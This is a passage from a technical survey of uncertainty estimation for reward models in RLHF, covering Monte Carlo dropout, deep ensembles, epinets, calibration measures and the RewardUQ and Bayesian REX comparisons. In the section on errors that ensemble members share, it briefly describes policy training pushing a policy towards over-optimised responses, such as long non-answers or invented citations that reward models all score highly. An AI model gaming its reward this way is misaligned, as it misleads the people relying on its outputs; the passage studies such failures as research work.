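Mehta and colleagues compute the mean and standard deviation of each token's log-probability over the masks, which discards the benefit of a shared mask. To build an interval for the implicit reward, they add up the means and the standard deviations separately, with a multiplier of c = 4. Adding standard deviations assumes that all the errors point the same way. In a separate check of the estimates, they add variances, which assumes that the errors are independent. For a response of 100 tokens, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, adding standard deviations gives 5,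 while adding variances gives a standard deviation of 0.5.

A better calculation would use the same dropout mask for both responses, sum each response's log-probabilities under it, take the difference, and repeat with other masks. The paper's formula for the standard deviation also doesn't subtract the mean. This is probably a misprint, but as written the formula would give high uncertainty to any improbable token.

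The check used 20,560 clues from the quiz show Jeopardy!. Log-probabilities varied most across masks for incorrect answers, and less for correct answers when the model answered. When the model abstained, the correct answer's log-probability also had a high variance. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the spread is at least correlated with the model's knowledge. I think this is fair, but the test doesn't separate the spread from the probability itself. A small change in a network's output moves the logarithm of a low probability much more than that of a probability near 1, so unlikely answers would show a larger variance anyway.

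### Whether the spread shrinks with data

Ian Osband raised the best-known objection in a 2016 workshop paper, *Risk Versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. With a fixed dropout rate, the spread need not shrink as data accumulate. For example, with a weight of 1, a feature difference of 1 and a dropout rate of 0.5, the margin is 0 or 2, so its standard deviation is 1 after 10 comparisons and still 1 after 10,000. A Laplace posterior with λ = 1 has a standard deviation of 0.58 after 10 comparisons and 0.02 after 10,000. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer argue more broadly that many of the most popular uncertainty methods are poorly suited to sequential decision problems. Choosing which pair to label next is one such problem.

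For dropout on a linear head, the variance of the margin is

p/(1 − p) · Σⱼ (wⱼΔⱼ)².

The formula does not include the number of comparisons, and it gives no uncertainty to a feature whose weight is zero. In the linear-head example, the untested politeness weight had a MAP value of 0 and a Laplace standard deviation of 1, but dropout gives it a standard deviation of 0, so every mask predicts an exact tie between two responses that differ only in politeness. The spread is thus largest for features that the comparisons have shown to matter, and it disappears for untested features if weight decay has pulled their weights to zero. Dropout in lower layers can avoid this, because it changes the features as well as the weights on them.

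Defenders of dropout can reply that the weights adapt to the dropout rate. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks with rates of 0.1 and 0.2 on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide, and the two networks' predictions had almost the same spread by the end of training. A wide network can also distribute a reward over many units. By the formula above, if 100 units contribute equally to a margin, its standard deviation is a tenth of what it would be with a single unit. But the experiment shows only that the weights compensate for the rate, and the reduction in standard deviation depends on the width of the network.

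Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, acknowledge that at a fixed dropout rate a network can reduce the spread of its predictions only by shrinking its weights, and could remove the spread entirely only with weights of zero, which would not fit the data. They therefore argue that the rate should fall towards zero as data accumulate. Choosing the rate by grid search on validation data means retraining at several rates each time the data set grows. They instead replace the on-or-off mask with a continuous approximation, so that gradient descent can learn the rate along with the weights. The KL term includes the entropy of the mask, which pulls the rate towards 0.5, while the likelihood pulls it towards 0 more strongly as data accumulate.

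The worked example shows what both adaptations do when a single unit carries the accuracy feature. It assumes that labellers prefer the more accurate response three times out of four and that λ = 1. The table gives the standard deviation of the margin when one response leads the other by 1 on accuracy. The learned dropout rate minimises the variational objective.

| Comparisons | Laplace | Dropout, rate fixed at 0.5 | Learned rate | Dropout, learned rate |
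|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| 400 | 0.11 | 0.54 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

With a fixed dropout rate, the spread grows with more data because the fitted weight moves away from zero. The average prediction is also wrong. After 400 comparisons, it gives the more accurate response a 62% chance of winning, although labellers chose it 75% of the time.

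When the dropout rate is learned, the spread shrinks much too fast. The distribution allows only two values for the weight, zero and the fitted value, so the learned rate is roughly the probability that accuracy doesn't matter at all. Forty comparisons nearly rule that out, but they leave considerable doubt about how much accuracy matters.

The change is less drastic in wide networks. Gal and colleagues fitted networks with three layers of 1,024 units to noisy points on a straight line. The learned dropout rates fell from near 0.5 with 10 points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the epistemic uncertainty fell too. This partly answers Osband's objection, because the spread does shrink, but it doesn't show whether the spread shrinks at the right speed.

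### Problems with the Bayesian interpretation

Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, found two mathematical faults, which affect different kinds of dropout. The first concerns Gaussian dropout, which multiplies units by Gaussian noise instead of switching them off. Its usual interpretation assumes a log-uniform prior, with density proportional to 1/|w|. This prior has infinite total mass, and the posterior generally does too. One of their examples is equivalent to a single Bradley–Terry comparison with a feature difference of 1, where the posterior has infinite mass both near zero and for large positive weights. More comparisons can't remove the infinite mass near zero, because a weight of zero gives every label a probability of 0.5.

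Cutting the prior off at a minimum and maximum weight makes the posterior proper but arbitrary. Hron and colleagues show that the posterior mean can tend to zero, any positive number or infinity, depending on how the two limits widen. They conclude that the method with this prior is a form of penalised maximum likelihood, and that its uncertainty estimates do not have the usual Bayesian meaning. A proper prior that isn't close to log-uniform would avoid the problem.

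On-or-off dropout, the kind in this section's examples, has a Gaussian prior and a proper posterior. Its fault is in the approximation. All of q's probability lies on a finite set of points, and a Gaussian prior gives any such set a probability of exactly zero, so the KL divergence between them is undefined. Gal and Ghahramani had got around this by adding a little Gaussian noise to the points, and Gal later suggested rounding all weights to a grid. Hron and colleagues prove that, as the noise shrinks or the grid gets finer, both remedies lead to the same objective once one subtracts a constant that grows without limit. They call it the quasi-KL divergence:

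QKL(q ‖ p) = E_q[log q(W) − log p(W)],

where W stands for the network's weights, q is now the probability of each point and p is still a density. Its gradients are the same as those of the existing training procedure, so nothing changes in practice for a fixed prior. The repair does not add any intermediate weight values to q, so it leaves the numbers in the table as they are.

The repaired objective is no longer a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood, so using it to choose λ could favour whichever prior the on-or-off distribution approximates best. Hron and colleagues suggest this may be why people have had to choose the prior by grid search on validation error.

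### Costs and current use

Monte Carlo dropout needs one training run and stores one set of weights. Mehta and colleagues considered ensembles and epistemic networks, which add layers that model randomness, but both needed more GPU memory than dropout. In their initial studies, dropout and epistemic networks performed about equally well.

If the dropout layer comes directly before the output layer, the rest of the network runs only once per response, however many masks are sampled. In Llama 3 8B, one of the models Mehta and colleagues trained, the output layer has about 525 million of the 8 billion weights, so each extra mask would add roughly a fifteenth of a forward pass. Dropout in every layer would need a full pass for each mask, although these passes can run in parallel.

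The implicit reward takes more computation than this suggests, because it needs the log-probabilities of two language models. In some experiments Mehta and colleagues put the policy and the reference model on separate GPUs. *RewardUQ* fine-tunes the whole policy for its dropout method, and because of the computation involved it tested that method only on models of up to 4 billion parameters. It tested linear heads on models of up to 32 billion.

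Monte Carlo dropout has few recent uses in reward modelling. *RewardUQ* (2026) cites two papers published in 2025, the published version of Mehta and colleagues' work and *DORM*, which uses uncertainty to estimate the quality of training comparisons and weight them accordingly.

For a reward model with a linear head, I see little reason to prefer dropout on the last layer to a Laplace approximation. The Laplace covariance takes one matrix inversion, narrows at roughly the right rate as data accumulate, and stays wide for untested features. Dropout makes more sense for a network already trained with it throughout its layers, or for an implicit reward, where there is no linear head and the simple Laplace formula doesn't apply. Even then, it is safer for ranking inputs by uncertainty at one point in training than for setting interval widths or comparing uncertainty before and after a round of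 labelling.

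## Deep ensembles as the alternative to a Bayesian posterior

Laplace approximations and Monte Carlo dropout estimate how much the weights of one trained network could vary. With a deep ensemble, developers instead train the reward model several times with some randomness in the procedure, score each response with all the resulting networks (the members), and treat disagreement among the scores as epistemic uncertainty. *RewardUQ* describes this as the predominant approach for reward models.

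### The mean and the spread

With K members, the reward is the average score and the uncertainty is the sample standard deviation:

r(x, y) = (1/K) Σₖ rₖ(x, y),  u(x, y) = √( Σₖ (rₖ(x, y) − r(x, y))² / (K − 1) ).

The average score r is useful even without the uncertainty estimate u, because it is less noisy than a single score. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used three members in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* and found that ranking responses by r − c·u worked about as well as ranking them by r. The benefit in their experiments seems to have come from averaging, not from the uncertainty estimate.

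A small ensemble estimates the spread poorly. If the members' scores are Gaussian, the relative error of u is about 1/√(2(K − 1)), which is 50% for three members, 35% for five and 16% for twenty. When the true spread is 1, u from five members falls between 0.35 and 1.67 in 95% of cases. If two responses have the same true spread and independent errors, one will have at least twice the u of the other about a fifth of the time. A small ensemble also has too few members to estimate a 0.05-VaR, just as ten dropout masks were too few. The lowest of five draws is on average at the 17th percentile, and it takes 19 draws for the lowest to be at the 5th.

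### Centring the members

The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't change when a constant is added to all of a member's scores for a prompt. Members can therefore end up with different constants, which inflates u, the sample standard deviation of their scores. If one member scores two responses 1 and 0 and another scores them 4 and 3, u is 3/√2, or about 2.1, for both responses, although the margin is 1 for both members.

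Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that rules using the median or minimum score fail more badly. If three members add constants of 0, 3 and 6 to their scores on some prompt, and those scores otherwise differ by less than 3, the minimum is always the first member's score and the median is always the second's. Under either rule, the ensemble then ranks the responses exactly as one of its members does.

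Their remedy adds a penalty γ(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))² to the loss for each comparison. The penalty depends only on the sum of the two rewards, so the second member can move from 4 and 3 to 0.5 and −0.5 without changing any predicted probability. However, the penalty applies only to training prompts, so the members' constants may still differ on a new prompt. When *RewardUQ* tuned γ for ensembles of small heads, zero was the best value for three of the ten backbones. For best-of-n sampling, a simpler remedy is to subtract from each member's scores that member's average over the n candidates, which cancels the constant exactly.

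### Where the disagreement comes from

Gleave and Irving gave each ensemble member a new random final layer before fine-tuning the whole network. They also gave each comparison a weight of 0 or 2 with equal probability, separately for each member. They reused these weights in every epoch, so each member learned from about half of the data. This is a version of the bootstrap, which refits a model to resampled data to see how much the fit changes. The weighting improved the uncertainty estimates slightly, but the confidence intervals with and without it overlapped. Members can also differ in the order they see the comparisons.

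With weight decay, the loss for a linear head on a frozen backbone has a single minimum. Ensemble members that start from different random weights therefore end up identical if they train to convergence on the same comparisons. They differ only if training stops early or if the data differ.

Gleave and Irving suspected that even fully fine-tuned members stay too close to the pretrained model they all start from. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by pretraining five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which controls the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, their accuracy on Reddit summaries was 71.4% with a standard deviation of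 0.8 points.

When choosing the best of 16 new responses, two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time, for both summaries and assistant replies, at every model size. Models that shared a pretraining seed with the model that picked the winner scored that response higher than models with other pretraining seeds did. This suggests that varying only the fine-tuning seed misses much of the uncertainty.

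### Rival or approximation

Ensembles can be seen as an alternative to Bayesian inference. They need no prior or posterior, and Zhang and colleagues cite the 2017 paper on deep ensembles as showing that ensembles outperform Bayesian neural networks. The members of an ensemble may also converge to quite different solutions, whereas a Laplace posterior covers only the neighbourhood of one.

On the other reading, an ensemble is a crude posterior. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) classifies it as a Bayesian neural network whose distribution over weights puts equal probability on K points, called particles. How good this approximation is depends on the source of the randomness, as the earlier linear-head example shows. In that example, the response that led by 1 on accuracy won three of four comparisons, the prior precision λ was 1, and the politeness feature never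 varied. The table gives the standard deviation of each weight across a very large ensemble.

| What varies between members | Accuracy weight | Politeness weight |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts, with ordinary weight decay | 0 | 0 |
| Bootstrap weights of 0 or 2, with ordinary weight decay | 0.50 | 0 |
| Anchoring | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Anchoring and bootstrap weights | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Exact posterior | 0.74 | 1.00 |

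Anchoring replaces the penalty that pulls every weight towards zero with one that pulls each member towards its own random start w₀, drawn from the prior:

λ/2 · ‖w − w₀‖².

The comparisons contain no information about politeness, so each member keeps the politeness weight it started with, and the spread of these weights equals the prior's. For accuracy, the comparisons pull all the members towards the same value, so the anchors alone give too little variation, and the bootstrap supplies the rest. If h is the curvature of the likelihood, the anchors contribute a variance of about λ/(h + λ)² and the bootstrap about h/(h + λ)². These add up to 1/(h + λ), the Laplace variance.

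An ensemble trained without weight decay gets part of this effect automatically, because gradient descent leaves weights at their initial values if the comparisons provide no gradient for them. But the ensemble's spread in those weights then depends on the default initialisation, which nobody chose to represent beliefs about human preferences.

*RewardUQ* adds an anchoring term to its ensembles to keep the members diverse. It tunes the term's strength on validation data, choosing from 0, 0.1 and 1 for the small heads, and does not tie it to the scale of the random initialization. The members are therefore not posterior samples in the sense of the table. For two of the ten backbones, tuning selected a strength of 0, which turns anchoring off.

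### Random priors and epistemic neural networks

Randomised prior functions give each member a second network, pₖ, with fixed random weights. The member's reward is fₖ(x, y) + pₖ(x, y), where fₖ is the trained network. Near the training data, fₖ learns to compensate for pₖ, but far from the data pₖ still affects the reward. For a linear model with weight decay on fₖ, this is the same as anchoring, because if fₖ has weights v and pₖ has weights w₀, their sum has weights w = v + w₀, and a penalty on v is a penalty on w − w₀. For deep networks the two methods differ, and the random network can add variation that a single anchored network would not produce.

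Osband and colleagues then express all these methods as epistemic neural networks, which compute f(x, z) for a random index z. For an ensemble, z is the number of a member. For dropout it is the mask, and for a Laplace head it is a Gaussian vector that shifts the weights away from the MAP estimate. They prove that any Bayesian neural network can be written this way, and that some epistemic neural networks are not equivalent to any distribution over the base network's weights.

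Their example of the latter is the epinet, a small network attached to an ordinary one:

f(x, z) = μ(x) + σᴸ(φ(x), z) + σᴾ(φ(x), z).

Here μ is the base network's output, φ(x) its features, σᴸ a trainable part and σᴾ a fixed random prior. During training, gradients from the epinet do not flow back into the base network. The index z is a Gaussian vector, and each new z gives a new plausible function. *Deep Exploration for Recommendation Systems* (2021) lists two limits of ensembles that the epinet addresses, the computation they require and the restriction to M posterior samples from M networks. With an epinet, the base network runs once per input no matter how many values of z are drawn. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) used 1,000 values.

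Osband and colleagues evaluate these models on joint predictions, meaning the probability of several labels together. In the toy case with two hypotheses, "prefers longer answers" and "prefers more correct answers", the chance that a labeller picks the short correct answer over the long wrong one is 0.5 before the deciding comparison. The chance that two independent labellers both pick it is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, because the first label is evidence about the second. A single network multiplies its two predictions of 0.5 and gets 0.25. Osband and colleagues prove that a low loss on joint predictions guarantees near-optimal decisions, whereas a model with a low loss on single labels can still lead to decisions no better than random guessing.

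On ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark, an epinet gave better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks and used fewer parameters than two of those networks. Its predictions for single images were about as good as the base network's. The result may not carry over to reward models, where the base network is a fine-tuned language model whose features may already have lost the relevant distinction.

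In reward modelling, the term "epistemic neural network" often refers to something simpler. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) use it in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, a system for choosing which responses to compare, for an ensemble of small heads on a shared, frozen backbone.

### What to replicate

The table compares five-member ensembles on a backbone with 7 billion weights and 4,096 features, with an assumed 6 million weights per LoRA adapter and about half a million per small head. Each small head has two layers of 128 units, as in *RewardUQ*.

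| Replicated part | Weights to store | Backbone passes per response | What the members share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model, pretrained separately | 35 billion | 5 | Architecture and comparisons |
| Whole model, pretrained once | 35 billion | 5 | Also the pretrained starting weights |
| LoRA adapters | 7.03 billion | 5 | Also the frozen weights |
| Small multilayer heads | 7.003 billion | 1 | Also every feature |
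| Linear heads | 7 billion plus 20,480 | 1 | Also every feature |

LoRA saves memory but little computation at prediction time, because the members' activations diverge starting at the first adapted layer and each member needs its own pass. An ensemble of separately pretrained models takes no more storage than an ordinary ensemble of whole models, but it requires five pretraining runs.

Zhang and colleagues compared three of these designs, each with three members, on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Their linear-head ensemble also trains the shared backbone. Training adapters on a general language model worked poorly, so they first trained the backbone and the heads on one set of comparisons, then gave each member an adapter and trained it on another set. In best-of-n sampling, the whole-model and adapter ensembles did best, and every kind of ensemble beat a single reward model. They could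 not use whole-model ensembles in PPO because they would have had to load all the reward models during training. After PPO, the adapter ensemble averaged 4.35 on the MT-Bench conversation benchmark and the linear-head ensemble 4.20, with errors of 0.12 and 0.10, so the difference could easily be chance.

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that an ordinary LoRA ensemble gave unsatisfactory uncertainty estimates, and suspected that its members were too similar. They stack the members' A matrices and add a term to the objective that favors a high ratio of the stack's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) to its overall magnitude. With five members of rank 8, this ratio is at most √8 ≈ 2.8 if the A matrices are identical, and can reach √40 ≈ 6.3 if they are all independent.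 Computing the singular values adds to the training time.

With Llama 2 7B, accuracy on held-out comparisons was 68.5% for one fully fine-tuned model, 71.0% for the plain LoRA ensemble and 72.0% for the diverse one. With a much smaller model, the three accuracies differed by at most 0.3 points. During policy training, the plain ensemble's spread rose quickly and then stopped separating good responses from over-optimised ones, while the diverse ensemble's spread kept rising gradually.

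The training objective makes the spread among ensemble members hard to interpret. Zhai and colleagues apply the Bradley–Terry loss to the ensemble's average reward, so two members that give a pair margins of 3 and −1 fit the label as well as two that both give 1. A member therefore need not be a plausible reward function on its own, and the diversity term encourages members to differ whether or not the comparisons leave the reward uncertain. *RewardUQ* instead averages the members' separate losses, so each member has to fit the data.

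The more recent *RewardUQ* comparison used ensembles of 20 small heads or 8 adapters, and tested the adapters only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because they required so much computation. The small heads, like the Bayesian linear head, did much better on backbones already tuned as reward models, so this less computationally demanding design depends on good features learned in earlier training.

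Two other methods reduce the computation an ensemble needs. The first averages the members' weights into a single network, which needs only one forward pass but leaves no disagreement to measure. For the second, Gleave and Irving suggested hypermodels, which learn a linear map from random noise to a network's weights to imitate a very large ensemble. In their experiments, the rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error rose from 0.25 with 3 members to 0.36 with 42, and they guessed that thousands might be enough.

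### Errors that every member shares

Disagreement among ensemble members can reveal only the part of their error that they don't share. Suppose each member's error has standard deviation s and the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.8. The expected variance among the members is then (1 − 0.8)s², which gives a spread of about 0.45s. The average of five members has an error with standard deviation √(0.8 + 0.2/5) · s, or 0.92s, about twice the spread. Adding members lowers this error to 0.89s at best and does not change the expected variance among them.

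Eisenstein and colleagues give an example in which every member of an ensemble of reward models trained to prefer helpful answers gave a positive score to a long reply that did not answer the question. Pretraining the members separately makes such agreement less likely, but they found that it did not eliminate it, and policy training can push the policy toward the cases that remain. All the members also learn from the same labels. If the labellers liked answers with citations and never checked them, members with different architectures and pretraining would probably all reward invented citations, and their spread on those answers would be small.

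## Calibration on inputs unlike the training comparisons

Held-out pairs from the training source can't reveal an error that all the labellers share, such as favouring responses with citations they haven't checked, because the same people judged the same kind of response. Developers need to know how the posterior's uncertainty behaves on responses unlike those in the training comparisons, such as those a policy writes after long training on the reward. Few experiments have tested this directly, and the usual calibration measures make the results hard to interpret.

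### Measuring calibration

Most papers report the expected calibration error (ECE), with pairs binned by predicted probability:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) · |fₘ − pₘ|.

Bin m holds nₘ of the n pairs, pₘ is the average predicted probability in the bin, and fₘ is how often labellers chose the response whose probability was predicted. Each pair is counted twice, once in each order, because "A wins with probability 0.8" and "B wins with probability 0.2" are the same prediction.

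A model that only guesses can have a low ECE, so *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado et al., 2019) also reports two scores that are best, on average, when the stated probability is the true one. The negative log-likelihood averages −log of the probability given to the actual label. The Brier score averages the squared difference between the probability and the label, coded as 0 or 1. A model that always answers 0.5 gets a negative log-likelihood of 0.69 and a Brier score of 0.25.

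*RewardUQ* extends the calibration error to intervals. Its upper bound on the probability that A beats B is σ(upper reward of A − lower reward of B). It sorts the pairs into bins by this bound and penalises a bin only if labellers chose A more often than the bound allows:

Σₘ (nₘ/n) · max(fₘ − uₘ, 0),

where uₘ is the average upper bound in the bin. Lower bounds have the mirror-image penalty. Swapping A and B turns one bound into the other, so the two penalties are equal, and *RewardUQ* reports a single expected bound calibration error (EBCE). It penalises only intervals that are too narrow, so a model that reports "between 0 and 1" for every pair gets a perfect score.

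The confident-true and confident-false rates show whether the intervals separate right predictions from wrong ones. A prediction counts as confident if the reward intervals of the two responses don't overlap. The confident-true rate (CT) is the share of all pairs that the model ranks confidently and correctly, and the confident-false rate (CF) is the share that it ranks confidently and wrongly. For a model with accuracy a, *RewardUQ* combines them into a ranking score:

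RS_α = CT / (a + α(1 − a)) − CF / ((1 − a) + αa).

With α = 0, the score is the fraction of correct predictions that are confident minus the fraction of wrong predictions that are confident. With α = 1, it is CT − CF. The table applies the score to a hypothetical model that ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly, at three interval widths.

| Intervals | CT | CF | Accuracy when confident | RS₀ | RS₀.₂ | RS₁ |
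|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (every prediction counts as confident) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Narrow | 0.60 | 0.08 | 88% | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Wide | 0.30 | 0.02 | 94% | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

*RewardUQ* uses α = 0.2, and at that setting the wide intervals score worse than no intervals, even though the model is right on 94% of the pairs where it is confident. Someone filtering training data for safety might well want the wide intervals.

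### What a single label cannot show

All these measures compare predictions with labels. Nobody observes the reward itself, and each label is only a noisy observation of the difference between two rewards. If people prefer A to B 70% of the time, the predictions of a perfect reward model will not match 30% of the labels on that pair.

Single labels also can't distinguish ignorance from a tie. If a posterior gives each of 1,000 pairs an average probability of 0.5, the pairs might all be true ties. Alternatively, half might have a true probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. Labellers split evenly in both cases, so the ECE is zero whatever the epistemic variance.

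Two independent labels per pair would distinguish ties from clear cases. If the true probabilities in the group average 0.5 and have variance v, two labellers agree on a fraction 0.5 + 2v of the pairs. That is 50% for ties and 82% for the clear cases, where v = 0.16. A posterior that reports an epistemic variance of 0.16 on such pairs therefore predicts 82% agreement, which people could check. The training and test sets in *RewardUQ* don't allow this check because they record only which response won.

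*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues that training on preference labels degrades calibration because the labels omit the annotator's confidence. An annotator who favours a response with confidence 0.51 gives the same label as one who favours it with confidence 0.99. The paper recommends collecting these confidences and training on them with the Brier score. The argument is strongest if annotators always choose the response they lean towards, since the reward model then learns a probability near 1 for pairs they found almost equal. If annotators choose at random according to the Bradley–Terry model, the reward model can learn the 0.51 from many labels on similar pairs.

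### How the spread behaves far from the data

The theory mostly concerns ReLU networks, whose output is a piecewise linear function of the input. As an input is scaled up by a factor δ, it eventually stays within one linear region, where the output grows linearly with δ. An ordinary classifier's confidence therefore goes to 1, however meaningless the input is. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this, because it only divides the outputs by a constant and they keep growing.

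Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that a Gaussian over the last layer alone is enough to keep confidence from approaching 1 as the input is scaled up by δ. The features grow in proportion to δ, so the output's standard deviation s = √(φᵀH⁻¹φ) does too. The mean m grows at the same rate, so in the approximation σ(m/√(1 + πs²/8)) the argument of σ approaches m/(s√(π/8)). The limiting confidence is about the posterior probability that the output has the same sign as m. Averaging over this Gaussian never changes the predicted class, whereas averaging over dropout masks can.

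In the earlier linear-head example, this limit was 0.76 after four comparisons. After 400 in the same proportion, the accuracy weight is nearly ten standard deviations from zero, and the limit is indistinguishable from 1. The guaranteed gap between the confidence and 1 shrinks as labels accumulate, even if the labels provide no information about the extreme inputs.

Kristiadi and colleagues trained classifiers on two similar classes of photograph from the CIFAR-10 data set, then tested them on images of random noise multiplied by 100. The ordinary network's average confidence was 98.9%, and a last-layer Laplace approximation reduced it to 50.6%. The approximation also reduced confidence on normal test images from 96.3% to 76.4%. It helped much less on real images of an unfamiliar kind. Across eight pairs of data sets, it increased how often a classifier was more confident on a familiar image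 than on an unfamiliar one by 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points. On handwritten digits, the approximation failed even on extreme noise, with an average confidence of 99.9%.

The noise results also depend on how Kristiadi and colleagues set λ. They argued that validation data near the training set can't determine it, so they chose the value that gave good predictions on validation images and high uncertainty on noise images. The scaled noise in the test is a version of the noise they used for tuning. *RewardUQ* tuned λ for its linear head only on ordinary validation pairs.

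Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) addressed the remaining overconfidence in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*. With finitely many features, the variance grows with the square of the distance from the data. Adding a Gaussian process that corresponds to infinitely many ReLU features makes the variance grow with the cube of the distance, so the standard deviation grows faster than the output and the probability returns to 0.5. Developers can add this process to a trained network without changing its predictions near the data.

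These theorems don't cover language reward models, because tokens can't be scaled up like numerical inputs. Most modern language models also rescale their final activations to a roughly fixed length before the output layer. For features of length ‖φ‖, the linear head's standard deviation can't exceed ‖φ‖/√λ, however unfamiliar the response is. Only the direction of the features can then distinguish unfamiliar responses from familiar ones, and feature collapse can prevent that. Trajectory rewards fit the theorems better, because the feature sum Φ(τ) grows with the number of steps.

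With dropout at rate p, if n active units contribute equally to a margin, the margin is √(n(1 − p)/p) times its standard deviation. At a rate of 0.05, that ratio is 4.4 with one unit and 44 with 100 units. The ratio stays the same as the features grow, so confidence under dropout also approaches a limit, but the limit depends on how many units contribute to the margin.

An ensemble has no such guarantee. Far from the data, each ReLU member's reward becomes linear, and the average probability tends to the fraction of members that give A the higher reward. Suppose five members were drawn independently from the four-comparison posterior, which gives a probability of 0.76 that the accuracy weight is positive. All five weights would be positive about a quarter of the time, and the ensemble would then become certain. Random prior functions reduce this risk by forcing some variety among the members.

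Larger ensemble members may make this worse. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) shows that when each member is itself an average of many models, the disagreement between members goes to zero as the averages get larger. It demonstrates this with random forests of increasing size. If a very large neural network acts like an average of many smaller ones, ensembles of such networks would also lose their disagreement, on unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones.

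### The RewardUQ comparison

The broadest test of reward-model uncertainty is *RewardUQ*, which compares small-head ensembles, LoRA ensembles, dropout on an implicit reward and the Bayesian linear head. The backbones are the general Qwen 3 models and Skywork reward models with up to 8 billion parameters. The researchers chose hyperparameters on UltraFeedback, which has about 62,000 training and 1,000 validation pairs. They picked the setting with the best ranking score among those with an ECE below 0.05 and an EBCE below 0.01 on the validation pairs. They then trained on UltraFeedback, a Skywork data set of about 77,000 pairs and the roughly 273,000 pairs behind the Tulu 3 language model.

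*RewardUQ* evaluates each trained model on RewardBench, whose four categories are ordinary chat, deliberately difficult chat, safety and reasoning. The paper computes the rates within each category, averages them across the categories, and derives the ranking score from the averages.

The Bayesian linear head had the best ranking score in most settings but trailed the ensemble of small heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The choice of backbone mattered more than the choice of method. The Skywork backbones improved both accuracy and the confident-true rate for linear heads and small-head ensembles. *RewardUQ* concludes that most earlier work, which started from general language models, could have done better with a backbone already tuned as a reward model.

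Increasing backbone size brought diminishing gains. Accuracy rose or levelled off, but the confident-false rate fell more slowly than the confident-true rate rose. *RewardUQ* attributes the flattening scores to overconfidence in the larger models. The smallest models mostly predicted probabilities near 0.5, and were slightly overconfident when they predicted probabilities further from it.

Calibration differed little between methods. In the diagrams for the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen models, every method had an ECE below 0.1 and an EBCE below 0.01. Across all the settings, the ECE typically stayed below 0.10 and the EBCE below 0.04. The main exception was the small-head ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose EBCE jumped sharply. The limits for choosing hyperparameters were 0.05 for ECE and 0.01 for EBCE, so the move to RewardBench may have worsened calibration, but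 the paper gives no side-by-side figures for familiar and unfamiliar pairs.

The overlap test for confident predictions weakens the comparison between methods because it ignores the correlation between the two responses' errors. It also depends on the multiplier c, which is 2 for the small-head ensemble and dropout and 0.5 for the Bayesian linear head. If both responses have a standard deviation of 1, the prediction is confident when the reward gap exceeds 4 with c = 2, or 1 with c = 0.5. Those gaps correspond to preference probabilities of 0.98 and 0.73. *RewardUQ* does not list c among the settings it tuned, so part of the linear head's lead could come from a value of c that happens to suit the ranking score.

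RewardBench is also only a mild shift. Its prompts are chat, safety and reasoning questions like those in large preference sets, and none of its responses come from a policy trained to score highly on the reward model being tested. *RewardUQ* deliberately leaves out policy training to study the uncertainty by itself. The low EBCE is also weak evidence, because the intervals are wider than they need to be and the measure doesn't penalise that.

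### Sampling, ensembles and dropout on Atari

Brown and colleagues compared Bayesian REX with an ensemble and a dropout model on inputs known to be unfamiliar. The ensemble had five T-REX networks, each trained from a different random initialization on different snippets of the 12 ranked demonstrations. The dropout model used a rate of 0.5 on the last layer, with the same mask for both trajectories in a pair and 50 masks at evaluation. Neither the ensemble nor the dropout model was trained on the unlabelled tasks that shaped the Bayesian REX features, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the posterior from the effect of pretraining.

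The table shows the true scores of agents trained on each reward. The published version swaps the Bayesian REX mean and MAP labels again, so the order below follows the paper's main results.

| Game | Bayesian REX, mean | Bayesian REX, MAP | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 5,505 | 5,870 | 5,925 | 7,243 |
| Breakout | 391 | 393 | 254 | 53 |
| Enduro | 488 | 135 | 282 | 112 |
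| Seaquest | 735 | 606 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,119 | 961 | 1,165 | 388 |

Brown and colleagues then computed the 0.05-VaR of the same checkpoint policies as before, from A (weakest) to D (strongest), and of the policy that does nothing. The units differ between methods, so only the order of the values within a row and method is meaningful.

| Game | Ensemble: A | Ensemble: D | Ensemble: do nothing | Dropout: A | Dropout: D | Dropout: do nothing |
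|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | −119.5 | −304.0 | −5,643.7 | −1.5 | 11.0 | −3,385.7 |
| Breakout | −506.3 | −2,140.0 | −95,987.2 | 5.2 | 28.5 | 3,912.4 |
| Enduro | −137.7 | 270.3 | −3,875.9 | 398.0 | 422.3 | 849.8 |
| Seaquest | −320.9 | −837.3 | −28,209.7 | 49.5 | 214.2 | 10,478.5 |
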